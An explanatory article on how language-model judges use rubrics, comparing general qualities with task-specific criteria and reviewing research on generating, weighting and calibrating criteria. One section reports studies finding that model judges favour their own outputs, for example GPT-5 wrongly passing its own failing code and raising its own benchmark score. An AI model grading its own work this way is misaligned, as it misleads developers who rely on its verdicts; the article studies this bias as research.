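# Evaluation criteria written by language models: general qualities and task-specific requirements

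## How a model judge uses a rubric

Large language models write more essays, medical advice, research reports and computer code than any team of people could read, and much of this output has no answer key. Developers therefore often have another language model assess it. A model judge (papers usually say "LLM-as-a-judge") is a language model that scores or compares the outputs of language models. Its prompt contains the task, one or more responses, and usually a description of a good response. Each standard in that description is a criterion, and a set of criteria is a rubric. People once wrote nearly all rubrics, but language models now write many of them, so language models may produce the response, the rubric and the judgment.

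### Scoring one response, choosing between two

A judge can score a single response (pointwise judging) or pick the better of two (pairwise judging). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a typical prompt for each. In the pointwise prompt, the judge has to reason step by step and then rate a response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. In the pairwise prompt, it has to determine which of two responses is better.

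Pairwise judging suits ranking models and collecting preferences, but it doesn't show whether the winner is any good. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) identifies grading, educational feedback and model training as uses that need an absolute score. Pairwise results also depend on what a response is compared with. Many benchmarks compare every model with one fixed "anchor" response, and *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) found the choice of anchor as important as the choice of judge. Absolute scores, however, tend to bunch up. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) attributed the advantage of pairwise judging to this problem. The pointwise judge ranked papers about as well but placed its scores badly on the scale, and the advantage disappeared after recalibration.

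Another weakness of a single rating for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity is that a 7 could mean the response is accurate but muddled, or clear but wrong. With a rubric, the judge scores each quality separately.

Until about 2023, people wrote any criteria a judge used, and those criteria stayed fixed. SummEval, a benchmark of news summaries, has human ratings of the same four qualities for every summary: fluency, coherence, consistency and relevance. *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) moved part of the writing to the model. People still supplied the criterion, for example a short definition of coherence with a scale from 1 to 5. The model then wrote its own evaluation steps, such as finding the article's main topic and key points, checking whether the summary covers them in a logical order, and assigning a score. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues,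 2026), a survey of the field, places G-Eval in a wider move from single overall judgments to explicit criteria. Later systems had the model write the criteria too, often a new set for every prompt.

### The parts of a rubric

Suppose a model has to use a news article to write three sentences telling commuters about a bridge closure. A small rubric for the task, with one judge's answers filled in, could look like this.

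| Criterion | Possible answers | Weight | Judge's answer | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the dates of the closure | Yes (1) or no (0) | 5 | Yes | 5 |
| Is clear to someone who has not read the article | Reader cannot tell which bridge is closed (0); can tell after rereading (0.5); can tell at once (1) | 3 | After rereading | 1.5 |
| Is three sentences long | Yes (1) or no (0) | 2 | Yes | 2 |
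| Recommends a detour that the article does not mention | Yes (1) or no (0) | −4 | Yes | −4 |

Three of these criteria take a yes/no answer; a rubric with only such criteria is a checklist. The clarity criterion has a scale, with a description for each level. The weight sets how much a criterion counts, and a negative weight makes the criterion a penalty. For a penalty, "yes" means the fault is present.

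*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source framework for judging with rubrics, takes two rules for writing criteria from educational testing. A criterion should measure one thing, because a low score on "accurate and well-written" is ambiguous. Levels should describe something observable, such as "cites at least three peer-reviewed sources" rather than "demonstrates excellent research". The framework also allows unordered categories, such as the type of error, and the answer "cannot assess".

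Model judges are less likely to match a reference label exactly on a graded scale than on a yes/no criterion. Rao and Callison-Burch tested Gemini 3 Flash on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations. It matched the reference label 87% of the time on factual accuracy, the one yes/no criterion, and 38–58% of the time on four graded criteria. On the graded criteria, it was within one step of the label 85–93% of the time. Because only one criterion was yes/no, the gap may be due as much to that criterion's subject as to its format. Liu and colleagues noticed in 2023 that one score, such as 3 out of 5, often dominates a judge's ratings. To address this, they averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. If a judge gives a 60% probability to 3 and 40% to 4, the final score is 3.4.

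A rating scale preserves distinctions that a yes/no answer loses. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared true/false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10 on medical and scientific questions. The ratings left fewer responses tied, but they were not consistently more accurate.

### From answers to a score

The usual score is a weighted sum of the answers, divided by the largest sum a response could reach:

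score = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ) ÷ (sum of the positive weights)

Here w is a criterion's weight and v is the value of the judge's answer, from 0 to 1. The divisor is the sum of the positive weights only, because a perfect response earns all of them and triggers no penalty. The bridge notice scores (5 + 1.5 + 2 − 4) ÷ 10 = 0.45. Without the 4-point penalty for the invented detour, it would have scored 0.85.

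A response that fails every requirement and also invents a detour scores −0.4. Autorubric raises negative scores to 0, but the formula in Zhang and colleagues does not. A rubric made only of penalties has no positive weights to divide by, so Autorubric starts the score at 1 and subtracts the share of penalty weight that the response triggers.

The score also depends on how a team counts "cannot assess" verdicts, so two teams with the same rubric and verdicts can report different scores. If the judge could not assess clarity, dropping that criterion from both sums would give 3 ÷ 7, or 0.43, while counting it as a failure would give 3 ÷ 10, or 0.30.

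### One call per criterion

Many systems send each criterion to the judge in a separate call to avoid the halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises the ratings of largely unrelated qualities. Psychologists documented this effect in human raters a century ago. A judge that reads the whole rubric at once might let its answer on one criterion influence the next. Autorubric makes separate calls by default, and its prompt instructs the judge to ignore the overall quality of the response.

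How much this helps depends on the judge and the material. Zhang and colleagues found that putting all the criteria into one call lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. The smaller of their two judges became more lenient, especially on criteria in the early and middle parts of the list. However, they measured accuracy against the majority vote of three stronger models, not human judgments.

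In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested six judges against human labels for 2,458 pairs of an output and a criterion. On research reports of about 7,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), judging several criteria in one call made little difference to accuracy. On transcripts of coding agents, which averaged 49,000 tokens, all six judges were less accurate with four or five criteria per call, often by ten points or more. The evidence for each criterion is scattered through a long transcript, and a judge given five criteria has to find all of it in one pass. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) ran three newer judges with grouped and separate criteria on nine sets of human-labelled responses and reached the same main conclusions with both methods. Separate calls cost more,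 but the cost rises much less than the number of calls.

Grading many responses in one prompt is another shortcut, but it can make verdicts depend on how the responses are batched. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) gave small open models 25 items at a time, then reshuffled the batches. On two of three tasks, detecting harmful comments and grading short answers, 11–22% of the verdicts changed. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so checking it alone would not have revealed the problem.

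### Measuring agreement with people

Preference accuracy is the share of response pairs in which the judge picks the response that people preferred. A judge that does so in 150 of 200 pairs scores 75%, while random guessing would score about 50%. The measure also works for pointwise judges if the response they score higher is counted as their pick.

Rank correlation compares two orderings and runs from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical). Spearman's version, for n items without ties, is 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an item's two ranks. If people rank four responses 1, 2, 3, 4 and the judge swaps the middle two, Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 0.8. Kendall's tau counts the pairs that both orderings arrange the same way, subtracts the pairs they arrange differently, and divides by the total number of pairs. In the same example, it is (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or 0.67. G-Eval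 with GPT-4 reached an average Spearman correlation of 0.514 with human ratings on SummEval, the best result at the time. Without the evaluation steps that the model wrote for itself, it still reached 0.500, so most of the correlation did not depend on those steps.

Raw agreement can mislead. If 90% of responses meet a criterion, a judge that always answers "yes" agrees with people 90% of the time and has learned nothing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

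kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which is how often two raters would agree if each kept their own proportion of yes and no answers but gave them at random. A judge that always answers yes gets a kappa of 0. In Peng and colleagues' study, two groups of annotators agreed on 90.4% of labels, which gives a kappa of 0.808 because chance agreement was near 50%. Two model judges in the Autorubric experiments agreed on 78.5% of verdicts, but their kappa was only 0.53. For graded criteria, researchers use a weighted kappa, which penalizes a disagreement of three levels more than a disagreement of one.

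Krippendorff's alpha serves the same purpose for any number of raters, and it tolerates missing ratings. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so raters who disagree 20% of the time when chance predicts 50% get an alpha of 0.6. Liu and colleagues quote an alpha of 0.07 for people comparing human-written summaries with model-written ones, which is so close to chance that the ratings give a model judge almost no human standard to match.

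The best model judges are about as accurate as people on concrete yes/no criteria. Peng and colleagues measured each judge's accuracy separately on criteria that the output met and criteria that it did not, then averaged the two. On research reports, the best judge scored 94.7% and human annotators averaged 94.5%. On coding transcripts, the best judge scored 89.4% and human annotators averaged 90.5%. These figures are for well-made rubrics, since the study had first removed ambiguous and unverifiable criteria, about 6% of the total.

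Judges appear less reliable on graded criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch compared them with decision models, which are classifiers that return probabilities and write no text. On all seven sets of graded responses, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels, so their agreement may reflect a shared error. On learner essays, the average weighted kappa was 0.38 between judges, 0.18 between judges and labels, and 0.50 between human raters.

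### The biases that rubrics are meant to reduce

Model judges respond to things unrelated to quality. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) lists three biases that earlier research found in pairwise judges: they are sensitive to the order of the answers, reward length, and favour their own outputs. Judges also give credit for headings, bullet points and bold type, whatever the content. Rubrics should help because they narrow the question. For example, whether a notice gives the dates of a closure has little to do with its length or formatting.

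The order of responses doesn't affect a judge that sees only one at a time, whereas pairwise systems usually run each comparison twice with the order swapped to control for this. But *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) cites evidence that the order of a rubric and the labels on its scores can also shift a judge's ratings, so Autorubric shuffles the options on a scale. Autorubric has no specific defence against length bias, and a longer response has more chances to satisfy a list of required points.

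A model judge can favor its own outputs even when the criteria are objective. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used criteria that a program can check, so that they knew every correct verdict. They measured how often a judge wrongly passed an output that had failed. On programming problems, where each criterion was a test the code had to pass, GPT-5 made this mistake 20 times as often with its own code as with code from unrelated models, although 97% of its verdicts were correct overall. The effect was much weaker for simpler instructions, such as "no commas", and was statistically clear for only two of twelve judges.

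On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by people, self-preference moved some scores by around ten points out of 100. GPT-5 raised its own score by about four points, enough to change the ranking of closely matched models. Criteria with negative weight were more vulnerable to self-preference than those with positive weight, and criteria about communication were more vulnerable than those about accuracy.

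Pombal and colleagues also compared judging formats on the instruction-following task. Self-preference was about equal with a rubric and with a single overall score, and much stronger in pairwise judging. Asking about one criterion at a time slightly increased self-preference, which is weak evidence against using a separate call for each criterion. Taking a majority vote of judges from five model families and dropping the criteria on which judges disagreed most each reduced the bias but did not remove it.

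## Choosing between general qualities and task-specific requirements

Model judges are most reliable on concrete yes/no criteria, but someone still has to decide what those criteria should cover. The rubric for the bridge notice includes both clarity, a general quality that applies to almost any text, and the closure dates, a requirement specific to that notice.

### Three levels of specificity

A general criterion names a quality that people could want in almost any response, such as clarity, humour or inspiration. A task-specific criterion follows from the task, and is either a task-type criterion, which applies to every task of one kind, or a prompt-specific criterion, which applies to only one prompt. Papers often call prompt-specific criteria "instance-specific" or "query-specific".

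| Level | Example | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| General | Is clear | Almost any prompt |
| Task-type | Guests can follow it on one hearing | Any wedding toast |
| Prompt-specific | Mentions the bride's late father | This toast |

You can tell how general a criterion is by checking whether it still makes sense for other prompts. Among criteria for a wedding toast, "is clear" works just as well for a question about income tax. "Guests can follow it on one hearing" works for other toasts but not for tax advice, and "mentions the bride's late father" works for hardly any other prompt.

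Whoever writes a rubric has to read the prompt to decide whether a criterion such as "is funny" belongs in it, because the same wording can describe a general quality or a task-specific requirement. For most prompts, humour is a general quality that isn't required, and in a notice about a bridge closure it would probably be a fault. If the prompt asks for five jokes about cats, humour is an explicit requirement, and a response without it fails.

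A criterion's specificity is also separate from how it is scored. A yes/no criterion can be general ("has no spelling mistakes"), and a graded one can be prompt-specific ("speaks warmly of the bride's father, from 1 to 5").

A writer can state the same requirement in more or less detail. Deng, Huang and Zhao (2026), in *From Cases to Criteria*, give the example of a dinner plan that must cost at most $180, including a mandatory 18% service charge for a party of six. Those figures are specific to one prompt, but "stays within the budget" fits any request with a spending limit. The paper sorts requirements into six groups: subject matter, the task itself, format, explicit constraints, general quality, and safety and policy. One criterion can belong to several groups. The dinner criterion, for example, both sets a limit and tests knowledge of how restaurants charge.

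Researchers make different choices about how specific criteria should be. *ActReview* (2026), a project on generating peer reviews of scientific papers, includes a rubric at the task-type level for comparison. It describes this rubric as fixed for all instances of a task, so the rubric can't adapt to the weakness that a particular review should address. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026), by contrast, uses a prompt that requires criteria tied to the user's request, "not generic writing advice". If a user asked for a funny toast, this instruction would keep humour as a criterion and would probably drop clarity.

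### Two toasts, two kinds of criteria

Suppose someone asks a model to write a two-minute toast for a shy sister's wedding. The toast should be funny and uplifting, and it should mention her late father. A judge rates two toasts from 1 to 5 on three general qualities, then checks them against four requirements specific to the prompt.

| Criterion | Toast A | Toast B |
|---|---|---|
| Humour | 5 | 3 |
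| Inspiration | 4 | 4 |
| Clarity | 5 | 4 |
| **General qualities** | **14/15** | **11/15** |
| Speaks as the bride's sibling | Yes | Yes |
| Mentions her late father | No | Yes |
| Lasts about two minutes | No | Yes |
| Does not put a shy bride on the spot | No | Yes |
| **Prompt-specific checks** | **1/4** | **4/4** |

The last check is an implicit criterion, which a good response should meet even though the prompt doesn't state it. Toast A is the better comic speech, but it runs for four minutes, calls the bride up to dance and leaves out her father, so the family would have to rewrite it before using it.

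Which toast wins depends on the weights. Let w be the share of the total weight that goes to general qualities:

score of A = (14/15)w + (1/4)(1 − w)

score of B = (11/15)w + 1(1 − w)

Toast A leads by 0.20 on general qualities and trails by 0.75 on the checks. If w is the weight on general qualities, A wins only when 0.20w is greater than 0.75(1 − w), so w must exceed about 79%. Each of the three qualities would then have to count more than five times as much as each of the four checks. With the weight split equally between the two groups, B wins by 0.87 to 0.59.

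The exact threshold depends on how ratings are converted to scores. The lowest rating is 1, so dividing by 15 gives even the worst possible toast 3/15. If a rating of 1 counts as zero instead, A's lead on general qualities grows to 0.25 and the threshold falls to 75%. This doesn't change the result here, but it could if the scores were closer.

Dropping the general qualities would be a mistake too. A toast C could pass all four checks and still be dull. It would then get the same checklist score as B, although the user asked for something funny and uplifting. Humour and inspiration are requirements of this prompt, even if the ratings for them are less certain because people disagree about what is funny.

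A developer could set the weights by hand or learn them from human ratings. The developer could also avoid most of the problem by using the checks to decide which toasts are usable and the general qualities to choose among those. Toast A would then be excluded before the comparison, however good its jokes are.

### Evidence for prompt-specific criteria

The toast example has its answer built in, so it can't show how often specific criteria help in practice. The most direct test comes from Dhole and Agichtein (2026), in *RubricRAG*. They used HealthBench, the set of medical conversations with physician-written criteria, and gave judges of several sizes from the Qwen model family one of four things:

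- no rubric, so that the judge gave a single overall score;
- five general criteria, namely accuracy, communication quality, completeness, context awareness and instruction following;
- 37 criteria shared by many conversations;
- the criteria that physicians had written for that one conversation.

Each judge had to score a good response above a bad one. A judge with a rubric considered one criterion at a time and added up the points. The good responses came from physicians. To produce the bad ones, the researchers gave a model the patient's question and criteria from unrelated conversations, then told it to satisfy those criteria.

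Prompt-specific criteria consistently gave the highest accuracy. The 37 shared criteria were also more accurate than no rubric. Coarser criteria often produced ties because the judges found that both responses satisfied them. For example, an answer about back pain can meet criteria for clarity and organization even if the patient asked about a fever.

However, the design favours prompt-specific criteria, because a response written to meet another patient's requirements has exactly the fault that such criteria catch. The faults of real responses are more varied. The labels "good" and "bad" are also questionable. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) found that the physicians' own rubrics scored the physician's response higher only about 60% of the time. It also found that the method typically made larger models' responses lose about 10% of the expert criteria and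 smaller models' responses about 20%, so many of the "bad" responses were still fairly good. The ranking of the four levels is plausible, but the size of the advantage of prompt-specific criteria on ordinary responses is uncertain.

#### Borrowing criteria from similar prompts

People wrote all the criteria in that comparison, and few developers can pay physicians to write a new rubric for every conversation. Dhole and Agichtein therefore tested whether a model could write them. Their method, RubricRAG, adds a retrieval step:

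1. A second model converts the new prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. The system compares this list with those of earlier prompts that already have human-written rubrics, and picks the most similar ones (20 for HealthBench).
3. The generator receives these prompts and their rubrics as examples, and writes criteria with positive or negative points for the new prompt.

To test the generated rubrics, they scored physicians' responses with them and with the physicians' rubrics, then correlated the two sets of scores. Without examples, the Spearman correlation was 0.43. Twenty random examples raised it to 0.47, and twenty similar ones raised it to 0.55. The generator's written reasoning was switched off for this best result; with reasoning on, the correlation was 0.50. Retrieving similar examples also beat two methods that trained the generator on the physicians' rubrics.

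In one conversation, a woman in labour at a small rural health post with no surgical unit asks what to do if there are complications. Without examples, the model wrote broadly safe criteria, such as recommending transfer to a better-equipped facility. With similar retrieved examples, it added criteria for monitoring mother and baby while they wait and preparing for transport, and a penalty for ignoring the post's limited resources. Neither set of criteria included the physicians' advice for a prolapsed umbilical cord, which is to raise the hips and avoid pushing the cord back in.

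Retrieval made the rubrics more repetitive. In the same example, one criterion rewards advice to transfer the patient and another penalizes failing to give it, so the same advice counts twice. By Dhole and Agichtein's measure, the share of near-duplicate pairs rose from 13% to 17%, but the generated rubric missed fewer of the physicians' criteria, 41% instead of 56%.

#### Specific criteria also have to be the right ones

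Deng and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer models and added RubricBench, a benchmark of 1,147 prompts about chat, coding, science, safety and instruction following. Each prompt has a human-written rubric and a human preference. The same judge, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, used every rubric. The table shows how often the judge agreed with the human preference on RubricBench, and how often it scored the physician's response above the deliberately bad one on HealthBench.

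| Rubric | RubricBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | not tested |
| Written by a model from the prompt alone | 47.1% | 40.0% |
| Written with random examples | 47.1% | 45.5% |
| Written with similar examples (RubricRAG) | 50.7% | 47.6% |
| RubricDuo | 53.3% | 52.0% |
| Written by people | 75.1% | 56.1% |

In the HealthBench figures, a tie counts as a failure, so the chance level is not 50%. On RubricBench, every rubric in the table is prompt-specific, yet the one the model wrote from the prompt alone improved accuracy by only 0.1 points, while the human-written one improved it by 28 points. Specificity evidently helps little unless the writer can identify which requirements matter. A model asked for prompt-specific criteria will always produce some, but they can look convincing without helping the judge.

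Similar prompts are an imperfect source of that knowledge. Deng and colleagues give the example of a request for a hotel that costs at most $300 for two nights, including taxes and mandatory fees. The closest earlier prompt might ask for a hotel at up to $300 per night, and copying its rubric would set the wrong limit and miss the fees. A rubric for a restaurant booking might check that the total includes the service charge, which is the kind of check the hotel request needs. Their method, RubricDuo, therefore links old criteria by the requirement behind them, such as staying within a budget, as well as by topic. It first drafts a rubric, then looks up old criteria with the same requirement and adapts the details.

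Another approach gives the generator general dimensions drawn from earlier prompts instead of the complete rubrics. On RubricBench, this did as well as RubricRAG (50.9%), but on HealthBench it hardly improved on the prompt alone (41.3%). Medical criteria may depend more on details that general dimensions omit.

A better generator reduces the benefit of examples. Deng and colleagues tested three generators on RubricBench. With the oldest, rubrics written from the prompt alone reached 45.5% and RubricDuo reached 55.0%, a gap of 9.5 points. With the newest, Qwen3.8-flash, the figures were 54.9% and 55.9%, a gap of 1 point. Rubrics from the newest generator still scored about 19 points below the human-written ones.

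Training the generator is an alternative to giving it examples. *Generating and Refining Dynamic Evaluation Rubrics for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wang and Blanco, 2026) describes training a model with 14 billion parameters by rewarding it when another model rated its rubrics highly. The trained model wrote better rubrics than a much larger proprietary one. On BiGGen Bench, a broad test of language models, the method reached 77% agreement with human preferences and a correlation of 0.51 with human scores. These results show that training can produce useful rubrics. But the paper covers rubrics for a whole dataset as well as for single instances, and the overall figures don't isolate the effect of writing a new rubric for each instance.

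### What shared criteria save

Writing criteria for every prompt is expensive, and they can't be reused for the next prompt. In *Health-SCORE*, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) looked for a compromise between general and task-specific criteria. They took the physicians' criteria for the HealthBench tasks that involve health data and grouped those that expressed the same principle. For example, one criterion might require a summary to preserve a patient's details and another might forbid invented laboratory results, but both require the response to be faithful to the evidence.

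A program first grouped roughly 5,000 criteria by similarity of meaning. Experts then adjusted the groups, removed outliers and wrote one shared criterion for each group, which reduced the set to 29. Two of the experts checked 500 of the assignments, about a tenth of the total, and agreed on 95% of them (kappa 0.9).

The 29 criteria still differ in how general they are. One is a general requirement that the response follow all relevant instructions. Another is that "the answer should provide a combination therapy", which would be wrong for most patients and seems to be left over from particular cases. A model therefore rates every criterion from 1 to 5 for its relevance to each new conversation, and the system keeps only those above a threshold. On average it keeps 11.5, close to the 10.5 criteria that physicians wrote per conversation. Its choices matched the physicians' rubrics 83% of the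 time.

This selection raised scores substantially. Yang and colleagues used the criteria as rewards in training and as instructions in prompts, then graded the resulting responses against the physicians' original criteria. The small model Qwen3-8B scored 0.345 out of 1 with selected criteria and 0.051 with all 29. GPT-5, which received the criteria only in its prompt, scored 0.597 with selection and 0.486 without. Many criteria in a long shared list don't apply to a given task, and including them seems to lower the scores of weaker models most.

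Shared criteria also did better than prompt-specific criteria written by a model. On the same health data tasks, Qwen3-8B scored 0.321 with criteria that GPT-4.1 generated for each prompt and 0.278 with a single instruction to be helpful and follow the user's request. Training on Health-SCORE came close to training on the physicians' own criteria. The 29 criteria were derived from HealthBench, which gives them an advantage on that benchmark, but they also gave the best results on CSEDB, a clinical benchmark with a different set of criteria. These results are indirect evidence for judging, because Yang and colleagues measured how well the criteria improved responses and didn't test whether a judge using them would pick the responses that physicians prefer.

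Reusing general criteria saves a lot of labour, but part of the saving depends on earlier work. Two experts validated Health-SCORE in several weeks, whereas 262 physicians worked on HealthBench over 11 months, but the two experts started from the physicians' criteria. A team in a field without such a collection would have to write a good sample of prompt-specific criteria before it could reuse what they have in common.

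### Comparing scores across prompts

Shared criteria also make it possible to compare responses to different prompts, which is hard to do with prompt-specific criteria. If a toast passes all four of its checks and a tax answer passes five of ten, the tax answer may be worse, or its rubric may be harder. Pairwise judgments have the same limitation.

Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem in search in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*. They wanted to score each document's relevance to a query on a scale that means the same for every query. A model judge first compares the documents for one query in groups of ten. A statistical model then uses these comparisons to calculate a score for each document, so that the difference between two scores gives the probability that the judge prefers one document to the other. These scores order the documents finely, but adding 5 to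 all of them would leave every difference unchanged, so the same score can indicate different levels of relevance for different queries.

The judge then asks five yes/no questions about every document, whatever the query:

1. Is the topic related to the query?
2. Does the document contain specific, useful information?
3. Does it discuss the particular person, thing or detail in the query?
4. Does it answer the main question directly?
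5. Does it treat the topic in depth?

The questions become harder to pass, like the items of an exam. Schmidt and colleagues use item response theory, the method by which exam boards compare students who sat different papers with some questions in common. It gives each criterion a difficulty β and a sharpness γ, which is how quickly the chance of passing rises with quality. For each query, the method finds two numbers, a stretch τ and a shift α, that best explain the answers:

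calibrated score = τ × raw score + α

probability of passing = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−γ(calibrated score − β)))

Suppose two documents from different queries each have a raw score of 1, and τ is 1 for both queries. If the first query's documents pass many of the questions, its shift might be 0.5, giving a calibrated score of 1.5. If the second query's documents pass few, its shift might be −2.5, giving −1.5. "Answers the question directly" has a difficulty of 0.71 and a sharpness of 1.16 in the study, so the first document has a 71% chance of passing it and the second has a 7% chance. The order of documents within each query never changes, because the stretch is always positive.

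To check the new scale, 46 annotators graded 2,268 documents without seeing the scores. Calibration raised the correlation between a query's average score and its average human grade from 0.538 to 0.795. The correlation for single documents, pooled across queries, also rose in each collection, from 0.64–0.69 to 0.75–0.83.

The exact criteria mattered less than one might expect. Schmidt and colleagues tried fifteen variants of the rubric on another collection. No clear difference between two search systems reversed unless the variant ignored the query or put all its criteria at one end of the difficulty scale. This suggests that criteria in a shared rubric should refer to the request and include some that most responses pass and some that few do.

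The result is about the relevance of documents and may not carry over to the quality of model responses. Search queries all involve the same kind of task, so five task-type criteria can cover them. For a collection that mixes toasts, tax questions and computer code, general qualities may be the only criteria that apply throughout, and a judge rates those less dependably.

The two benefits of sharing criteria also conflict. Health-SCORE works because it drops criteria that don't apply to a prompt, while the calibration relies on asking the same questions about every document. A team that selects criteria for each prompt gains relevance but can no longer assume that a score of 0.7 means the same thing across prompts.

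### When a judge may not need criteria

Some comparisons are easy enough without a rubric. Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, tested whether a judge could use checklists only when it was unsure. GPT-4o wrote the checklists by six methods:

- a baseline prompt that asked for concrete yes/no questions about essential requirements;
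- the baseline with half as many questions;
- the baseline with one and a half times as many;
- a version that also considered what a correct answer might contain;
- a version in which the model criticized and rewrote its own checklist;
- the prompt from an earlier checklist method.

The judges were GPT-4o and seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each judged every case ten times without a checklist. For pairs of responses, the researchers counted the votes for the less popular response (3 in a 7–3 split). If the count reached a threshold, the judge evaluated the pair again with a checklist. For single responses, the researchers used the spread of the ten scores instead of the vote count.

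Six methods and eight judges give 48 combinations. Using checklists selectively made a statistically significant difference in 20 of them on 885 pairs of responses, and in none on 250 single responses scored from 1 to 5.

The two datasets differ in how much people agreed, as well as in format. People agreed on over 90% of the pairs, but the 1-to-5 scores come from InFoBench, where the correlation between experts was only 0.35 on the easier tasks and 0.52 on the harder ones. A checklist can hardly bring a judge closer to human scores when the humans differ this much, and with only 250 responses a small improvement would be hard to detect. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) describes how three experts gave each InFoBench response a general score and also answered yes/no questions about its particular instructions. Those answers might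 have made a better target than the scores.

No method of writing checklists was best for every judge. In pairwise judging, six of the eight judges did worst with no checklist, so having one usually helped somewhat. Considering the correct answer when writing the checklist worked well for GPT-4o in both kinds of judging, while self-criticism led to its worst pairwise result. Considering the answer leaves the judge little to work out when a task has one correct answer, which writing a toast does not. For example, when the problem was to find the derivative of 2x² + 5x, this method produced a check for 4x + 5.

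Furuhashi and colleagues also removed single questions from the checklists of the smallest Qwen judge. Where a checklist had moved the judge away from the human scores, removing any one of about 40% of its questions brought the judge closer again. But people who read a sample of these harmful questions considered over 85% of them usable, and most of the usable ones overlapped with questions that people had written. A sensible criterion can therefore make a judge less accurate, and people won't find the problem by reading the rubric.

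Criteria can also make a judge less accurate when the judging format doesn't suit the question. *CriterAlign* (2026) tested how well judges predict which of two pieces of code people prefer. A judge with no criteria was right 60.4% of the time. When it scored each response separately on generated criteria and added up the results, accuracy fell to 47.5%, and letting a model set the weights raised it only to 49.6%. An existing rubric method reached 61.8% once it compared both responses directly on each criterion. People choosing between two programs weigh strengths against flaws, such as better looks against a missing button, and separate scores lose part of that comparison.

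Furuhashi and colleagues tested older judges, and newer ones may need less help from written criteria. Still, human-written rubrics in the RubricBench test raised the accuracy of a much more recent judge by 28 points. Repeated votes can also fail to identify judges that need help. Votes that vary are a sign of uncertainty, but a judge that favours its own outputs may do so in every vote.

### Choosing a level

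These results suggest deciding in the following order.

1. **Try the judge without criteria** on a sample of responses that people have already compared. If its choices are stable and agree with theirs, a rubric will add cost and perhaps error. It may still be worth having if someone needs to know why a response lost.
2. **If a missed requirement would make the response useless, write prompt-specific checks.** They should come from a person who knows the task or from a model that has seen human-written rubrics for related prompts. Criteria that a model writes from the prompt alone have to beat the judge without a rubric before anyone relies on them.
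3. **If there are many prompts of one kind, collect task-type criteria** from a sample of good prompt-specific rubrics, and select the relevant ones for each prompt. If scores have to be comparable across prompts, keep a small set that every response faces, and report that score separately.
4. **Add a general quality when the prompt asks for it,** or to choose among responses that have passed the specific checks. Its weight should be too small to rescue a response that fails them.

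For a single toast, the four checks come first, followed by ratings for humour and inspiration. A company generating thousands of toasts could use the same task-type criteria for all of them, such as whether guests can follow the speech on one hearing, but it would still need a separate check for the bride's father.

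## Having a model write criteria from the task

The simplest way to get a rubric is to give a model the task and ask for one. This takes a single call and no human ratings, but on RubricBench such a rubric improved the judge's accuracy by only 0.1 points. Researchers have tried to improve on this by giving the model extra material, such as web pages, sample responses, old rubrics or deliberately flawed answers, and by training it to write criteria.

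### Asking for criteria directly

An early method came from Saha, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Branch-Solve-Merge Improves Large Language Model Evaluation and Generation*. A single model compares two responses in three steps:

1. **Branch.** The model reads the user's question, but not the responses, and writes a list of criteria with a short description of each.
2. **Solve.** It scores both responses on each criterion in a separate call, for example from 1 to 5.
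3. **Merge.** A program adds up the scores, or the model reads the separate judgments and picks a winner.

The system then repeats the scoring with the responses in the opposite order and declares a tie if the winner changes.

Saha and colleagues tested the method on the writing questions in MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations with human preferences. With LLaMA-2-70B as the judge, agreement with people rose from 0.43 without criteria to 0.55 with them. The share of verdicts that depended on the order of the responses fell from 52% to 17%. GPT-4's agreement rose less, from 0.59 to 0.62, and it remained about as sensitive to order.

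Most of the improvement seems to come from making several separate judgments, and the criteria themselves may contribute little. When LLaMA wrote criteria but applied them all in one call, agreement stayed at 0.43. When it used no criteria but took a majority vote over as many calls as the separate judgments would need, agreement reached 0.52. The criteria were also fairly general. For writing questions, the most common were clarity, relevance and creativity. Their descriptions were sometimes more specific, as when the description of relevance for a question about a trip to Hawaii mentioned must-see attractions.

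*TICKing All the Boxes* (Cook, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2024) had a model write a separate checklist for each instruction, and a judge then answered the checklist's questions about the response. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with a plain request for criteria, using the same newer model to write both the checklists and the criteria. On average over nine sets of response pairs, the judge picked the better response 71.0% of the time with the checklists and 70.1% with the plain request. With a recent generator and a careful prompt, the checklist method seems to add little.

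### What to ask for

Yang and colleagues published a version of their prompt for generating rubrics. The table lists its main demands, with examples for the wedding toast.

| Demand | Criterion that breaks it | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Test one requirement at a time | Mentions her late father and lasts two minutes | Two separate criteria |
| Include the facts needed to judge | Is the right length | Has 250–300 words, or about two minutes of speech |
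| Don't repeat another criterion | Refers to the bride's father (when another criterion already requires a mention of him) | Keep one of them |
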